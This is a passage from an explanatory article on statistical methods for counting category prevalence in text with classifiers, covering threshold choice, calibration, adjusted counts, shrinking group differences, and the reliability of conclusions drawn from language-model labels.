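| 1,000 more plain reports replaced irrelevant ones, and each kind is as likely to be positive as before | 28.0% | 28.0% | 41.1% |

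In the second row, averaging understates the change, and the scores would need the odds correction. In the third row, the adjusted count overstates the change. The new scores alone are not enough to prove which assumption is right.

Card and Smith tested both methods on collections divided by date. One collection held news articles that annotators had coded for how they framed an issue, and another held Amazon reviews that readers had rated as helpful or not. On these two, averaging worked best when the researchers had tuned the classifier for calibration, and the adjusted count was worse on average than simple counting. On the other two collections, restaurant and business reviews sorted by city and tweets sorted by sentiment, no method was clearly best. The adjusted count did clearly better only when the researchers removed tweets of one class to create a large change in the class shares.

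Forman's own tests used artificial changes of this kind. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) notes that most if not all of the performance results it discusses for this type of correction come from controlled tests where the assumption holds, and that problems elsewhere should not be surprising. Tests can also unfairly favour averaging, because a method that stays close to the training share does well whenever little has changed. *Multi-Label Quantification* (2022) criticises an earlier averaging method for using a test so undemanding that repeating the training share scored reasonably well.

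Using simulated data, Wu and Resnick (2024) show in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that the wrong assumption causes much larger errors when the classifier is weak. In one simulation, the prevalence rose from 20% to 60% while each class kept the same distribution of scores. Averaging calibrated probabilities gave an estimate of 52.6% with a strong classifier but only 23.9% with a weak one. In another, the distribution of scores changed while the meaning of each score stayed the same. A method that shares the adjusted count's assumption gave 63.1% with a strong classifier (the correct figure was 59.7%) and 98.0% with a weak one (the correct figure was 33.4%).

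Forman's "cannot work" is therefore too strong, but anyone who averages the scores has to defend an assumption. Card and Smith's assumption seems more natural for harmful advice, which people judge by reading a report, though it could still fail if a new chatbot made a familiar kind of complaint more likely to be justified. An organisation that can sample the new collection needs neither assumption. Card and Smith think the best approach in that case is almost certainly to label a few hundred random texts and report the share of positives.

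### Counting values in news and manifestos

*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of these methods on text. It uses ValueEval'24, a collection of 2,648 news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, which its organisers machine-translated into English. The labels record which of 19 human values, such as achievement or security, each sentence appeals to. For example, a sentence about underwater noise harming marine animals appeals to "Universalism: nature". A team of annotators for each language marked the values, and curators then reviewed the labels and kept only the dominant values of each sentence, so secondary values are missing by design.

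Yeste and Rosso trained a combination of classifiers about as good as the best published ones for the English version, and compared its counts with the expert labels of 14,569 test sentences. The counts depended heavily on the threshold:

- The default threshold of 0.5 found 39% too few mentions of values.
- A threshold tuned for macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the 19 values) found 28% too many.
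- Prevalence-matched thresholds came within 1% of the total, with practically the same macro-F1.

To set a prevalence-matched threshold, the researcher takes a separate labelled sample and finds the score at which the classifier marks a value as often as the annotators did. If they marked it in 3% of sentences, the threshold is the score that only the top 3% of sentences reach. The number of false labels in that sample then equals the number of missed ones. Thresholds set on only 50 labelled documents typically gave counts within 4.4% of the correct total.

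Tuning for F1 raises the count because F1 doesn't include the sentences that the classifier correctly leaves unmarked, so a low threshold gives the best F1 for a rare value. Yeste and Rosso cite a proof that the best threshold for a perfectly calibrated classifier is half the highest F1 it can reach, which would put the threshold at about 0.17 here. Their tuned thresholds were between 0.23 and 0.29, but the raw scores in that range were too high, since only 18% to 20% of the sentences with those scores carried the value.

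The raw scores looked well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.012, but averaging them overcounted mentions by 14%. Each value appears in about 3% of sentences on average, so an excess of 0.4 percentage points is a large relative error. After Platt scaling, averaging the scores gave the correct total.

Prevalence-matched thresholds gave correct totals for the whole collection, but the total for a single language was off by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%.

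All these percentages measure agreement with the recorded labels. If a value appears in 10% of sentences but the curators kept it in only 7%, a prevalence-matched threshold is set to flag 7%, so even a perfect result in this test undercounts the value by 30%. Yeste and Rosso acknowledge that some of the "excess" mentions at lower thresholds may be secondary values that the curators dropped. The test therefore can't establish which threshold best estimates how often the texts appeal to a value at all. That would require a sample in which annotators marked every value.

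### Why differences between groups shrink

Researchers often want to compare groups, and a method that gets the total right can still get the comparison wrong. Yeste and Rosso give an example in which a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. The classifier finds half of the sentences with the value and wrongly marks 5% of the others:

| | Manifestos | News | Difference |
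|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the value | 14% | 6% | 8 points |
| Correctly marked | 7% | 3% | |
| Wrongly marked | 4.3% | 4.7% | |
| Total marked | 11.3% | 7.7% | 3.6 points |

The average of the two groups is 9.5%, close to the correct 10%, but the difference has shrunk by more than half. If the error rates are the same in both groups, then

counted difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference,

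which is 0.45 × 8 = 3.6. A missed positive can occur only where the value is present and a false one only where it is absent, so the errors lower the higher count and raise the lower one, relative to each other. Labelling errors have the same effect. If labellers mark 40% of positives everywhere, a difference of 10 points between two groups becomes 4 points in the recorded labels.

Averaging calibrated probabilities can also shrink the differences between groups, because scores that are right overall can be too low for one group and too high for another. In the earlier example, short and long texts all scored 0.30, so the two averages are equal despite the real difference between the groups.

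To measure the effect, Yeste and Rosso fitted a line to the estimated differences plotted against those in the expert labels. A slope of 1 means that differences keep their size, and a slope of 0.6 means that a difference of 10 points appears as 6. They compared manifestos with news on all 19 values, and every pair of languages:

| Method | Estimated total / recorded total | Slope, manifestos and news | Slope, languages |
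|---|---|---|---|
| Count at 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Count at the macro-F1 threshold | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Count at prevalence-matched thresholds | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted count (prevalence-matched) | 1.04 | 2.56 | 1.60 |
| Repeated reweighting of the probabilities | 0.98 | 3.90 | 2.02 |

The last two methods assume that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in every group. They got the overall total nearly right but inflated the differences between manifestos and news, by as much as 3.9 times. For example, the value "Universalism: concern" was 10.2 points more common in manifestos in the expert labels, but the adjusted count put the difference at 30.4 points.

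The assumption was badly wrong for that value. Among sentences without the value, the classifier wrongly marked 8.1% in manifestos and 2.8% in news as having it. Among sentences with the value, it found 55% in manifestos and 41% in news. These unequal errors exaggerated the difference between the two groups, which roughly offset the usual shrinkage. The adjusted count corrected only for the shrinkage. Prevalence-matched counts had a slope near 1 because the two errors cancelled out, and researchers can't rely on that happening in another collection.

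### Correcting each group with its own labelled documents

One remedy is to divide the counted differences by the slope found in a labelled sample. This raised the slope for languages from 0.58 to 0.90 but also magnified random errors, so the average error over all language differences grew from 1.29 to 1.54 points. The slope also has to come from the same kind of comparison. When Yeste and Rosso used the slope for languages to correct differences between manifestos and news, the correction inflated those differences by about half.

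Using labelled documents from every group worked better. Yeste and Rosso averaged the calibrated probabilities within each language, then added the classifier's average error on that language's labelled documents. This is prediction-powered inference applied to each group separately. The method detected 86% of the 126 language differences that were statistically significant in the expert labels, compared with 74% for the labelled documents without the classifier and 49% for prevalence-matched counts. The average error fell to 0.94 points.

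These results used about 58 labelled documents per language. With about 22, the method still detected more of the significant differences than counting did (60% compared with 51%), but with about six it did worse than counting. The method brought no improvement for manifestos and news, where the counts were already close.

Some of the gain may have come from reproducing the annotation teams' habits. The French and English teams marked a value in 30% of their sentences and the Hebrew team in 86%, and the texts are unlikely to differ that much. A correction based on each team's labels restores both real differences between the texts and differences in how the teams worked. The archive would have the same problem if two offices received the same number of harmful-advice reports, but labellers marked 40% of them in one office and 80% in the other. The average scores could then be 7.7% and 15.4%,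 and correcting each office with its own old labels would preserve the false difference. To remove it, the same reviewers would have to check a random sample from both offices.

### Conclusions drawn from labels made by language models

Many researchers now have a language model label their texts and then analyse the labels statistically as if they were correct. Yeste and Rosso tried this with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024. Depending on the set-up, its count of value mentions ranged from 54% too low to 86% too high. In the expert labels, the value "Stimulation" was 4.8 points more common in manifestos than in news, but in Gemma's labels from one prompting method, it was 3.2 points more common in news.

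Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied how often such labels lead to wrong conclusions. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not, because of the choice of model, prompt or settings. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and checked whether the results agreed with those from human labels.

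The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and for half with the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and framing. It was highest, at nearly 70%, for results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. More accurate models had a lower risk, but the wording of the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation that the researchers could account for.

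A researcher could easily manipulate the results on purpose by choosing among the tested models and a handful of rephrased prompts. She could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, hide 98.1% of the real effects, and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real effects.

The 31% includes results that moved from just under the significance limit to just over it, even if the estimated effect hardly changed. Human labels served as the truth, although they have faults of their own. The models are at least a year old and current ones are far more capable, so the rates may have fallen. But even highly accurate models sometimes gave wrong conclusions, so it would be unwise to assume the problem has gone away.

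Asking a model the same question several times adds little information. Zhang and Martinez had seven open models each judge ten times whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. On the main set of questions, the ten judgements gave only as much information as one or two independent ones, because a model that misjudged an item usually misjudged it again.

Even a small number of human labels helps protect against false discoveries. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, analyses using only 100 human labels found an effect in about 10% of cases where there was none. Adding the models' labels without correction raised this to between 30% and 40%. Statistical corrections also reduced false effects to the expected level, but the share of real effects missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*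 (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) lists free software for such corrections, including prediction-powered inference. All of this software relies on a set of carefully checked labels, and if those labels leave out the same positives as the old ones, the corrected result will too.
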